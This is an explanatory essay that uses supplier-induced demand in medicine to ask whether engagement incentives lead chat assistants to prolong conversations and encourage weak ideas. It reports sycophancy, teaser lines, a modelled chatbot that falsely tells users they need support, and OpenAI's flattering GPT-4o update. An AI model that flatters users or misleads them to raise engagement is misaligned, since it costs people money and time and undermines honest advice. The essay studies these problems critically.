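# Induced demand in chat assistants: do engagement incentives prolong conversations and sustain weak ideas?

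## Induced demand and chat assistants: the background

A surgeon advises a patient to have an operation of doubtful value, and will earn a fee for performing it. A user shows a chat assistant a plan for a business that will probably fail, and the assistant calls the plan strong and offers to draft the letter to investors. Both the patient and the user have asked for advice from a source that knows more about the subject than they do. In each case the source recommends more of its own services, and neither person can easily tell whether they need them.

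Economists have studied the surgeon's case since the 1970s under the name supplier-induced demand, which is use of a service that results from the seller's advice and that a fully informed customer would not have chosen. When the sellers are doctors, many writers call it "physician-induced demand". A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers a user's messages with a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation. Whether assistants induce demand depends on how developers train them and how closely their situation resembles a doctor's.

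### Fees, and services that buyers cannot judge

Under fee-for-service, a patient or insurer pays the doctor for each service, whatever the result. According to Evans (1976), in *Beyond the Medical Marketplace*, the designers of Canada's public health insurance assumed that disease arises independently in the population and requires a definite amount of care, so a public agency need only pay the bills. Apart from some limits on elective surgery, nothing in the scheme stopped payment for unnecessary procedures. Evans's examples were the removal of healthy appendixes and "ritual tonsillectomies".

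The main alternative is capitation, a fixed payment per person per period regardless of how much service the person uses. This reverses the incentive, because an extra visit takes up the doctor's time and brings in no extra money. The worry is then that patients will get too little care.

Paying sellers by quantity does no harm when buyers know what they need. A filling station earns more on every extra litre, but drivers know when the tank is full. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, uses petrol as its example of an ordinary good and contrasts it with clothes, which buyers have to inspect first, and wine, whose quality they learn by drinking it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni added another category, the credence good, a service whose need or quality the customer cannot judge even after buying it. Medical treatment is the standard example,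 and car repair is another. If a car needs only an adjustment and the garage replaces the whole engine, the owner can't tell from how the car runs that the replacement was unnecessary, because it would have run after the adjustment too.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, separates three ways a seller can take advantage of this: overtreatment (an expensive repair where a cheap one would do), overcharging (a cheap repair billed as an expensive one), and undertreatment. Asking the mechanic for the old part, as drivers are sometimes advised to do, guards against overcharging because the part proves that the mechanic did the work. It guards against overtreatment only if the driver can tell whether the part was worn out. Chat users are like a driver who always gets the old part back. They can see every message they received,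 but they may be unable to tell whether they needed it.

Induced demand corresponds to overtreatment, but steering the patient is also a large part of a doctor's job. Wilensky and Rossiter (1983), in *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care*, distinguished care that a doctor initiates from care that a doctor induces. Using interviews with some 14,000 American households, they estimated that doctors had arranged about 39 per cent of all outpatient visits in 1977, typically by booking the next appointment during the current one. Much of that was presumably sound follow-up. Under the definition they adopt, a doctor induces demand only by recommending care that a patient with the doctor's own knowledge would not think worth the price.

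*Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014), a review of the evidence, uses a rival definition from the health economist Thomas McGuire, for whom inducement means influencing a patient's demand "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". A physician who recommends too much surgery but sincerely believes in it induces demand under the first definition but not under McGuire's. The first definition is much easier to apply to software because nobody has to settle what a language model believes. Applied to assistants, it gives the informed-user benchmark, which is what the user would choose knowing everything relevant that the assistant knows or could find out. An assistant that proposes a next step has initiated something, but it has induced demand only if the user, so informed, would have declined.

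### From hospital beds to doctors' advice

The idea of induced demand has its roots in a 1959 report by the American health researcher Milton Roemer and a colleague, which showed that places with more general hospital beds per 1,000 people also had more days of hospital care per 1,000 people. Roemer also drew on a natural experiment, a single hospital that had added a large number of beds. The finding that hospital beds, once built, tend to fill became known as Roemer's law, and it influenced policy for decades. *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* (Delamater, Messina and colleagues, 2013) reports that 35 American states still ran "certificate of need" programmes at the time, which required a hospital to show unmet demand before it expanded.

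Roemer's law does not explain why the beds fill. Perhaps patients had been going without care they needed, or planners had put the beds where more people were ill. Doctors who are dimly aware of empty beds may also admit patients more readily, without thinking about income. The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* warns that people often confuse this last pattern, in which care follows capacity, with induced demand, in which a seller's influence changes what the customer wants.

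Evans (1974), in *Supplier-Induced Demand*, argued that doctors can exert "direct, non-price influence" on the demand for their own services because they know so much more than patients. Normally, when more sellers enter a market, prices fall and customers buy more because the product is cheaper. But if doctors with fewer patients respond by recommending more care, the quantity of care can rise with no fall in price, and the price may even go up. Using Canadian and American data, Evans estimated the response of services to the number of doctors at around 80 per cent, or roughly 8 per cent more services where there are 10 per cent more doctors.

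Economists have disputed the size of the effect ever since. Victor Fuchs estimated in 1978 that 10 per cent more surgeons led to about 3 per cent more operations. Mark Pauly used a survey of individual patients and concluded in 1980 that the issue could safely be ignored. Estimates for hospital beds varied just as widely. In *Bed availability and hospital utilization* (1983), Ginsburg and Koretz noted earlier results ranging from no effect to a one-to-one relationship. They found that 10 per cent more beds raised hospital use by about 4 per cent among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Delamater and colleagues studied more than a million admissions in Michigan and also found that greater bed availability was associated with more hospital use.

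Recent papers describe the evidence for supplier-induced demand differently. *Studying supplier-induced demand in healthcare* (2025) calls it strong, while *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* (2023) calls it "typically indirect", since most studies rely on aggregate records and never observe what passed between doctor and patient. Both can be right, because they are partly about different things. There is good evidence that doctors change what they do when their pay changes. It is harder to show that a patient who understood the situation would have refused the extra care, and Johnson points out that some responses to fees would appear even if every patient were fully informed. A claim of induced demand in chat assistants likewise has to show that people use a product more after a change in its design and, which is harder, that they would have declined the extra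 use if they had understood the situation.

### How training shapes an assistant's replies

A newly built language model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers train it further to be helpful, using a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The score often comes from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like any given reply. The assistant then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on people's choices. Developers also use other rewards, such as whether code passes its tests.

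This process can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If the people comparing replies even slightly prefer those that agree with them, the model will learn that preference along with their others. The result is sycophancy, which is agreement or praise based on what the user wants to hear rather than on the merits. A simple test is to submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. Because the plan is identical, a large difference in the verdict must come from something other than its merits.

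Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages per conversation, time spent or days on which a user returns, whereas human preference is a judgement about a reply. The return rate is the share of users who come back within a day, week or month. A company can track these figures without training on them, but some developers do train on them. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a method that uses people's reactions by the end of a conversation to make the replies that led to stronger engagement more likely. It also notes that length is a reasonable sign of engagement in casual chat, but that in emotional support it matters more whether people express their feelings and recognise their problem.

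Scores of this kind do not always track what they are meant to measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers tuned for engagement over 15 rounds in 15 months. In one round, the reward model preferred the new version in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, an unusually high figure, but engagement among real users fell. Tuning for engagement can therefore fail to increase it, and the reward score alone does not show how users behaved.

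High engagement also does not show whether users were badly served. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) concerns Ash, a mental health assistant, and treats returning to it as a precondition for clinical benefit. Heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire, though people who are getting better may simply be more willing to continue. Still, a patient who attends every session of a useful course of therapy is highly engaged without this being induced demand.

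### Longer conversations and weak ideas

An assistant could serve its users badly in two ways, which need separate tests. It could prolong the conversation past the point where an informed user would have stopped. One way to do this is with a teaser, a closing line that hints at withheld information to prompt another message, such as an offer to reveal the one mistake most founders make. It could also keep the user working on a weak idea, meaning a project whose expected benefit to the user doesn't justify the time, effort and money it still requires, given what could be known at the time.

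Suppose a user has spent $15,000 on a houseplant subscription service and needs another $10,000 to launch it. If the chance of success is one in ten and success would be worth $40,000, the expected benefit is $4,000. That is less than the remaining $10,000 cost, so the idea is weak by that definition. The $15,000 doesn't count because it is gone whatever the user decides. If the chance of success were one in two, the expected benefit would be $20,000 and the project would be worth finishing. If the user launches with a one in ten chance and succeeds, the idea was still weak when the assistant encouraged it.

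Either harm can occur without the other. The houseplant seller might ask one question, get three sentences calling the plan excellent, and spend the $10,000. A message count would miss that harm because the conversation was so short. Teasers can also prolong a chat about films by perhaps twenty minutes when no project is at stake. Long conversations are not always harmful, however. Another user might exchange eighty messages with an assistant about rent, margins and competitors' prices, and then drop the project. That conversation may have been very valuable to the user, but a message count would wrongly flag it as a problem.

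The two may well occur together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat histories of people, many of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots, and estimated how much longer a conversation continued after different kinds of message. Messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something were among those most strongly associated with a longer continuation. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a user already absorbed in a grand theory is likely both to prompt such messages and to keep writing.

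### How far the comparison with doctors holds

The comparison with medicine is strongest where the same party gives advice and supplies what it recommends. Some countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that whoever prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. There is no such separation when an assistant assesses a business plan, recommends a financial forecast as the next step, and writes the forecast. There is also a knowledge gap, at least when a first-time founder asks about markets or company law. The gap runs the other way for users' savings, patience and other options, which the assistant has little information about unless users mention them, though doctors also lack such information about their patients and can ask for it.

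It is less clear what corresponds to the doctor's income. A surgeon who recommends an operation receives the fee, but a language model earns nothing, and any financial motive belongs to the company that trains it. That motive can affect a reply only through the choice of reward signal, the instructions given to the model, or the decision about which version to release, and any of these might fail to transmit it. Sycophancy could also arise from human preferences without any commercial aim, which would leave the user no better off. Even among people, financial incentives do not fully determine behavior. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which studies language models as sellers of expert advice, observes that credence-goods markets often work better than theory predicts, partly because human experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. It leaves open how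 honest language models would be in the same position.

Pricing weakens the analogy further. Many users pay a flat monthly fee or nothing at all, while each message adds to the company's computing costs. Taken alone, this resembles capitation and should push towards shorter answers. But a subscriber who stops using the product may cancel, so the company can have reason to want frequent visits even when it gains nothing from one more message. With no charge per message, users also resemble fully insured patients, who have little reason to turn down a service that might do some good.

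A chat user can also leave easily, by closing the window or putting the same question to a rival assistant within a minute, whereas a patient in pain who doubts a surgeon's advice has to find another surgeon, wait for an appointment and perhaps pay again. The ease of leaving should limit how far an assistant can prolong a conversation against a user's wishes. It offers less protection against a weak idea, since a user who has just heard that the plan is excellent has no obvious reason to ask anyone else.

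## Defining inducement so that it can be tested

To show that an assistant induced some of its use, a tester needs a benchmark to compare that use with. The informed-user benchmark comes from medicine. In *Physicians as Agents*, Pauly (1980) describes a perfect agent as a doctor who orders exactly the care that patients would choose if they had the doctor's information and knowledge.

The benchmark changes what users know, but not what they want or how much money and time they have. Pauly points out that doctors usually know more than patients about how treatment produces health, but only patients know how much they value health compared with other things. A doctor with no selfish motive may therefore recommend the wrong amount of care by misreading the patient. An assistant can misread a user in the same way, and so can a tester. If a retired engineer enjoys building a machine that will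 never sell, advice to carry on may be good, but a tester who looks only at likely sales will misjudge it.

Prices also complicate the benchmark. Even a fully informed patient may want a scan that costs more than it is worth if insurance pays for it. Likewise, an assistant has not induced a message that an informed user on a flat fee would send anyway, even if computing the answer costs the company more than the answer is worth. The benchmark does count the user's own time, which in a long project may matter more than any expense.

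### A project worth dropping, and one worth finishing

A hypothetical project pays $20,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It needs 100 more hours of work, and the user could earn $30 an hour doing something else, so finishing it costs $3,000 in forgone earnings. It is worth continuing only if the chance of success is above 3,000/20,000, or 15 per cent.

Suppose the best estimate anyone could make of the chance at the time is 10 per cent. The expected payoff is then $2,000, and going on loses $1,000 in expectation. The assistant suggests 25 per cent, which raises the apparent expected payoff to $5,000 and makes continuing look like a gain of $2,000. The user then puts in the hundred hours with the assistant's help. An informed user would have stopped, so the assistant has induced the extra use.

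Now suppose the true chance is 20 per cent and the user believes it is 10. Left alone, this user would drop a project with an expected gain of $1,000. An assistant that persuades the user that the chance is 20 per cent adds as much use as before, but this time the user benefits. The message logs in the two cases could look much the same, with some encouragement followed by a lot of work. Labelle, Stoddart and Rice (1994), in *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*, complained that after twenty years of research economists had hardly looked at how inducement affects patients' health. Their framework considers both whether the care works and how faithfully the doctor acts for the patient.

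Advice changes the decision only when it moves the user's estimate across the 15 per cent threshold. If the true figure is 10 per cent and the user already believes 18, an assistant that merely agrees has not caused the user to continue, because the user would have continued without it. But an honest assistant would have said 10 per cent and saved the user $1,000 in expectation. A tester should say whether a result compares the assistant with no assistant or with an honest one. Users who are told 25 per cent also do not always believe 25 per cent. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, argue that users discount the sycophancy they expect, so slanted advice mainly misleads those who are naive about it.

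The example also treats the hundred hours as a single block, which real projects seldom are. Suppose that the first ten hours, which cost $300, would reveal for certain whether the project will succeed. One time in ten it will, and the user spends another $2,700 to collect $20,000. Otherwise the user stops. The expected gain is 0.1 × $17,300 − $300, or $1,430, even though the chance of success is still only 10 per cent. An informed user would therefore agree to more work on a doubtful idea if the assistant recommended a cheap test of it.

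### Why use, satisfaction and failure are poor evidence

Companies can measure use easily, but a return visit has many possible causes. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a system at Meta that includes a classifier trained to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one. They warn that this measure does not separate users who came back because the assistant was useful from those who came back because it was not. For example, a user may return with the next task after the assistant's code works, or return to get broken code fixed.

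Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness, which is that they can come too early. The user who heard "25 per cent" probably liked the answer, but a rating at the end of the chat would come a hundred hours before any evidence about the project. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that the sycophancy learned from such ratings can extend to encouraging risky actions, which also tends to score well over short periods. For a credence good, even a much later rating may be uninformative.

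A project's eventual outcome is also poor evidence of whether the encouragement was right, though it seems more objective. Suppose 100 users each have a 20 per cent chance of success and all of them continue. About 80 will fail, but the encouragement was still right because the 20 successes are worth more than all the lost hours. If the chance is 10 per cent, about ten users will clear $17,000 each and may well credit the assistant, but the group as a whole will lose $100,000. Tests therefore have to use the chance of success at the time of the advice, which is harder to establish than the outcome and open to reasonable disagreement.

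### What holds a doctor back

The benchmark does not explain how far an adviser will depart from it. The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* quotes Pauly's supposition that doctors would rather tell the truth but would "surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income". McGuire and Pauly (1991) built this trade-off into a general model of the doctor as an agent who values income but dislikes both effort and inducing demand.

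Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, give a version that is easy to follow because the doctor has one decision to influence, whether a birth is vaginal or by caesarean section. In the late 1970s American obstetricians charged around 40 per cent more for a caesarean, which often took less of their time. Income in this model means earnings minus the value of the leisure given up, so it already allows for effort. The doctor goes on inducing until the next small amount is no longer worth it. In simplified notation, that happens where

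v × a × d = c

Here v is the value to the doctor of one more dollar, a is the number of extra caesareans that a little more inducement produces, d is the extra net income from each, and c is the doctor's personal loss from inducing that much more. That loss may come from conscience, as in McGuire and Pauly's model, or from patients who stay away after a doctor gets a reputation for overtreating. David Dranove developed the reputation idea in *Demand Inducement and the Physician/Patient Relationship* (1988), in which the amount of inducement depends partly on how well the patient can diagnose compared with the doctor. He thought the model suited any expert who both diagnoses a problem and recommends the remedy.

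Suppose an insurer cuts the fee for one service by 20 per cent. Inducing that service now brings in less (d falls), so the doctor has less reason to induce it and more reason to turn to services whose fees have not changed. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the doctor is also poorer, so each extra dollar matters more (v rises), which gives the doctor a reason to induce more of everything. This is the income effect. For the service with the lower fee, the two effects oppose each other.

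The two effects can cancel. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the doctor's entire income comes from this one fee, and the doctor does not mind extra effort. After the cut, the doctor earns 20 per cent less per service, but each dollar is worth 25 per cent more to them, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. The product v × d is unchanged, so the doctor induces exactly as much as before. Gruber and Owings conclude that a fee change with no measured response does not rule out inducement, and studies of pay have to find ways around this.

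McGuire and Pauly show that doctors maximise profit if there is no income effect and aim for a target income if the effect is very strong. In the second case, a doctor who earned $200,000 from 2,000 visits at $100 each would respond to a fee cut to $80 by arranging 2,500 visits. McGuire (2000), in *Physician agency*, concluded from the evidence that the target-income theory is wrong, though doctors do seem to care about more than profit.

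McGuire also separates induced demand from two other ways doctors affect the amount of care. They can fix the quantity on offer, because a patient cannot buy spare treatment from another patient, and they can change the quality of care. Neither requires the patient to believe anything false. A doctor may offer "the full course or nothing" to someone who understands the choice and would have preferred half. For this reason, as Johnson explains, a departure from the patient's ideal amount of care is not enough to prove inducement. Likewise, an assistant that delivers a ten-page report one page per message raises the message count tenfold without changing what the user wants or believes.

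### What a trained model has in place of income and conscience

For an assistant, each term in the doctor's calculation has one counterpart for the company and another for the model. The doctor's income corresponds to the company's revenue and the model's reward signal. Meta's classifier shows how a company could favour engagement without changing the reward signal. Li and colleagues use their predictions of whether users will return as part of a larger score, not as a training objective. The score helps staff decide which model versions and standing instructions to test on real users. In 113 later comparisons, it never predicted a significant rise in engagement where the experiment found a significant fall, or the reverse. It gives a company an easy way to favour versions that bring people back, although Li and colleagues say that experiments and human review should still decide what to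 launch.

For a chat assistant, the counterpart of effort is mostly computing cost, which the company pays. This cost affects the length of replies only if developers build it in, for instance by reducing the reward for every extra paragraph.

Developers can penalise flattery and false claims during training, and this penalty has the same effect in the equation as a doctor's discomfort, whether or not the model has anything like a conscience. The reputation at stake is the company's. In Dranove's theory, reputation restrains the expert, but for an assistant it may have the opposite effect. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that gains only when users believe its assistant is as reliable on their topic as advertised, and not from agreement itself. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best when the assistant exaggerates,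 because a well-informed source's answers would differ more from what users already think. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best when the assistant moves some answers towards the user's existing opinion, where fewer people will check them. This result is theoretical and depends on how people check, but it means that a tester who finds sycophancy cannot conclude that a reward for agreement caused it.

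The income effect may have no counterpart inside training. A poorer doctor values the next dollar more, but standard training methods add up rewards, so each point counts the same however many came before it. Putting more weight on engagement should then push towards more inducement, with no opposing effect to hide it. A company can still have an income effect if falling revenue leads it to put more weight on engagement. A model may also fail to pick up the incentive, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists limited data, too little training and training that settles on another strategy as possible reasons.

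### A chatbot that overstates need

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) presents a small model of inducement by a chatbot offering emotional support, which the user either needs or does not. Before the chatbot sends any message, the probability of need is p. The user's threshold, x, is the lowest probability of need at which it makes sense to engage. The chatbot scores 1 if the user engages and 0 otherwise, whether or not the user needs support. The user gets 1 − x for engaging when they need support, x for staying away when they do not, and 0 for the wrong choice.

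Users engage anyway if p is above x, but when p is below x, nobody engages without a push. The developer decides in advance how often the chatbot will tell people that they need support, and users know this policy but not whether they need support themselves. A developer who wants engagement would tell everyone in need, so the remaining choice is the false-message rate, t, which is the share of people without a need who get the same message.

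Users who receive the message work out how likely it is to be true. A share p of all users need support and hear so, and a share (1 − p)t hear so falsely, which makes the probability of need, given the message, p/(p + (1 − p)t). Users will act on the message as long as this is at least x. The chatbot gains from every false message that users still act on, so the best rate for engagement brings the probability down to exactly x:

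t = p(1 − x)/((1 − p)x)

With p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, this is 0.15/0.35, or about 43 per cent. Among 100 users, 30 need support, and the assistant tells all of them so. It also falsely tells 30 of the other 70 that they need support. Sixty people therefore engage, twice as many as need to. The message is just believable enough because half of the people who receive it do need support.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that these lies raise engagement without lowering users' expected payoff. This is true compared with having no chatbot. Without one, nobody engages, and the 70 users without a need get 0.5 each, an average of 0.35 across all 100 users. With the lying chatbot, the 30 in need and the 40 who are correctly left alone get 0.5 each, so the average is still 0.35. A chatbot that always tells the truth would raise the average to 0.50. Its message would make need certain, so under the model's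 own payoffs the 30 users who receive it would engage, the other 70 would stay away, and all 100 would choose correctly. *Sweet Little Lies* instead assumes that users would ignore a truthful chatbot, and treats it as if it were silent.

| Chatbot's policy | Share of users who engage | Average payoff to users |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0% | 0.35 |
| Always truthful | 30% | 0.50 |
| 43% false-message rate, known to users | 60% | 0.35 |
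| Tells everyone they need support, and users believe it | 100% | 0.15 |

The lying chatbot leaves users 0.15 worse off on average than honest advice would, which is the full value of the information to them. A company would miss this harm if it compared its product only with having no product. The harm shows up under the informed-user benchmark because 30 of the people who engaged would have stayed away if they had had the chatbot's information.

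In the bottom row of the table, users with the same payoffs take every message at face value, and they would do better with no chatbot. The reassuring result in *Sweet Little Lies* therefore depends on users knowing how often the chatbot lies. The model takes that assumption from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), whose opening example has the same numbers. A prosecutor faces a judge who thinks that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that wrongly points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent, and obtains convictions 60 per cent of the time. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must by law report its full outcome. Training does commit an assistant to a policy in a loose sense, as Cheng and Reshidi note, since a company cannot weigh each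 query individually. But no law requires a company to publish its false-message rate, and users could hardly work it out from their own conversations.

Users in the model are better protected if they set a higher bar for engaging or have some private sense of their own state. If they engage only when need is at least 75 per cent likely, the best false-message rate for the chatbot drops from 43 to about 14 per cent. In an extension that adds the private sense, Pahuja and colleagues find that the chatbot must lie less often to be believed even by users who feel fine. When that sense is right three times in four, the rate is again about 14 per cent. A first-time founder with no feel for the market has little protection of this kind.

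### A checklist for testers

The tester does not have to show that anyone meant to mislead in any of these cases. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and stress that it can arise without the designers intending it. A video service trained to maximise watch time might learn to start people on long series, because viewers dislike abandoning what they have begun. Deception is a narrower category, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines as deliberately causing false beliefs. The paper also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and leaves people able to judge it. Inducement can involve deception, manipulation or rational persuasion. A carelessly optimistic forecast, argued openly and coherently, can keep a user on a weak idea as effectively as a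 lie. The Incidental Economist makes a similar point about doctors, who may induce demand with no financial motive when patients simply defer to them.

A claim of induced demand can therefore leave out intent and covertness, but a tester should look for evidence on four other points:

1. Incentive. Did the reward signal, the standing instructions or the choice of which version to release favour more use? An incentive alone does not show that the assistant responded to it.
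2. Influence on the user. Did the replies change what the user believed or did? The answer can depend on whether the comparison is with an honest assistant or with none. In the invented project, the assistant had influence if the user would otherwise have put the chance of success below 15 per cent.
3. Departure from the benchmark. Would an informed user with the same goals and options have chosen less? In the project the answer is yes at a true chance of 10 per cent and no at 20. The user's opinion before the chat is a poor substitute for this benchmark because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, people change their minds anyway and often for the better.
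4. Harm. What did the extra use cost the user on average, in money, time or missed alternatives? It was $1,000 in the project, and might be twenty minutes where a teaser prolonged a chat about films.

Influence and departure together are enough to establish inducement. Harm determines how worrying it is. Evidence about the incentive helps in choosing a remedy, because an assistant that flatters users for reasons unrelated to the incentive will probably keep doing so after the company changes how it makes money.

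## Who gains when a conversation continues

Several groups of people link a company's revenue to its assistant's replies. Customers or advertisers pay the company. Managers set goals, such as more daily users, for the teams that build the product. Engineers choose the reward signal for training, and whoever approves a release picks from the resulting versions.

A tester who suspects a conflict of interest can check price lists and contracts to see what brings in revenue, internal goals and launch decisions to see what managers count as success, and reward signals and their weights to see what training favours. Outsiders can usually read only the price lists. They have to piece together the rest from company statements, leaked memos and interviews with employees.

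A company's incentive to prolong conversations may not affect its assistant. For example, a company funded by advertising could still judge its chat team on whether users finish their tasks. Sycophancy can also arise without a commercial motive. A tester can therefore use the business model to decide where to look, but not to conclude how the assistant behaves.

### What one more message earns

Charging by the token comes closest to fee-for-service. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. The customer pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, so a longer answer earns the provider more whether or not it is better. Individual chat users rarely pay this way. The buyers are mostly developers and businesses, who can watch the bill and switch to a rival. A business that pays by the token but charges its own users a flat fee will want short conversations, even though its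 supplier gains from long ones.

A flat subscription is closer to capitation, giving the provider a reason to save computing and an opposing reason to keep subscribers from cancelling. The saving matters because OpenAI's computing power cost more than $9 billion in 2025, against revenue of $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Limits on free plans add another incentive. A free user who keeps reaching the limit has a reason to buy Go, an $8-a-month plan that OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes as offering more messages, file uploads and memory. A long conversation can therefore lead to a sale even if none of its messages earns anything.

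With advertising, a third party pays for the user's attention or for a click. The value of one more message then depends heavily on the subject of the conversation, as some invented figures show.

Suppose an average reply costs the company 1 cent to compute. If the company charges by the token and the average reply is billed at 3 cents, it makes a profit of 2 cents on each extra reply. If it charges a $20 monthly subscription instead, it loses 1 cent on each extra reply. A hundred extra replies a month then cost it $1, which it recovers if they reduce the subscriber's chance of cancelling that month by 5 percentage points, since 5 per cent of $20 is $1. If subscribers who stay tend to stay for many months, a much smaller reduction is enough.

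If the user pays nothing and advertisers pay $3 a click, revenue depends on what the chat is about. In a chat about a film, an ad might follow one reply in ten, and one viewer in a hundred might click. Each reply would then bring in 0.3 cents on average (0.1 × 0.01 × $3). In a chat about which accounting software to buy, an ad might follow every reply and two viewers in a hundred might click, which would bring in 6 cents a reply.

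| How the company earns money | One more reply earns | It costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 cents | 1 cent | +2 cents |
| Flat subscription | nothing directly | 1 cent | −1 cent, before any effect on cancellations |
| Ads by the click, chat about a film | 0.3 cents | 1 cent | −0.7 cents |
| Ads by the click, chat about accounting software | 6 cents | 1 cent | +5 cents |

Based on these figures, the company would want the film chat to end and the software chat to continue. It would also have an interest in users keeping weak ideas, because someone still planning a houseplant subscription service may need web hosting, packaging and accounting software that they wouldn't need if they dropped the plan.

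### What advertisers pay for ChatGPT's ads

According to OpenAI's advertiser help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. They can also have the system look for people likely to buy something or take another chosen action, while still paying by the click. OpenAI suggests a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers often pay less than they bid because OpenAI runs a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the amount needed to beat the runner-up. OpenAI also weights bids by relevance, so a more relevant ad can win against a higher bid. The ads appear below ChatGPT's replies, but not for users on the Plus, Pro and business plans or for accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s.

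Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that advertisers in OpenAI's ad pilot could buy only views, which reward a company for every extra reply with an ad under it. By the end of August 2026, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This weakens the link between ad revenue and conversation length, since a click takes the user out of the chat.

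Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that a user's intentions become clearer over several turns. A first message might ask about accounting software, and a third might mention twelve employees and an April deadline, which helps to choose an ad that the user will click. OpenAI has built its ad system to use such detail. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that interprets intent across several turns and runs the ad auctions.

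OpenAI's advertising revenue is growing fast but is still a small part of its income. The company reported in August that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current pace. In early December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These are annualised run rates, which extend a short period's revenue to twelve months, and a pace set around one of the busiest shopping days of the year may not last. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* for a company-wide run rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of November, of which ads would be about 4 to 6 per cent.

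凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, of whom 100 million pay. If the other 1.1 billion saw all the ads, each would bring in $1.80 to $2.70 a year. A Go subscription at the American price brings in $96 a year, as much as the ads shown to 35 to 50 free users. This estimate is rough, because Go subscribers also see ads and OpenAI does not show ads in every country. Even so, OpenAI currently gains far more from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user more ads, and people who come back often are presumably the most likely to subscribe.

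### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 ChatGPT carried no ads, nearly all its users paid a flat fee or nothing, and each additional message from them cost OpenAI money. Yet that month the company released a version that it withdrew within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what happened, as does a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

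Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the *Times* that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues could not see why that mattered, because until then OpenAI had judged projects by whether the technology impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

The update was to GPT-4o, the default model. OpenAI's engineers trained it with several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful, and whether users liked them. For this update they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data.

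Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI also said that people who tried the new model seemed to like it, and that such tests measure usage patterns, among other things. Neither account includes figures.

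Before a release, Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tries out the model by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the *Times* that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts the company had a warning and gave more weight to good test results, but the accounts differ on how specific the warning was.

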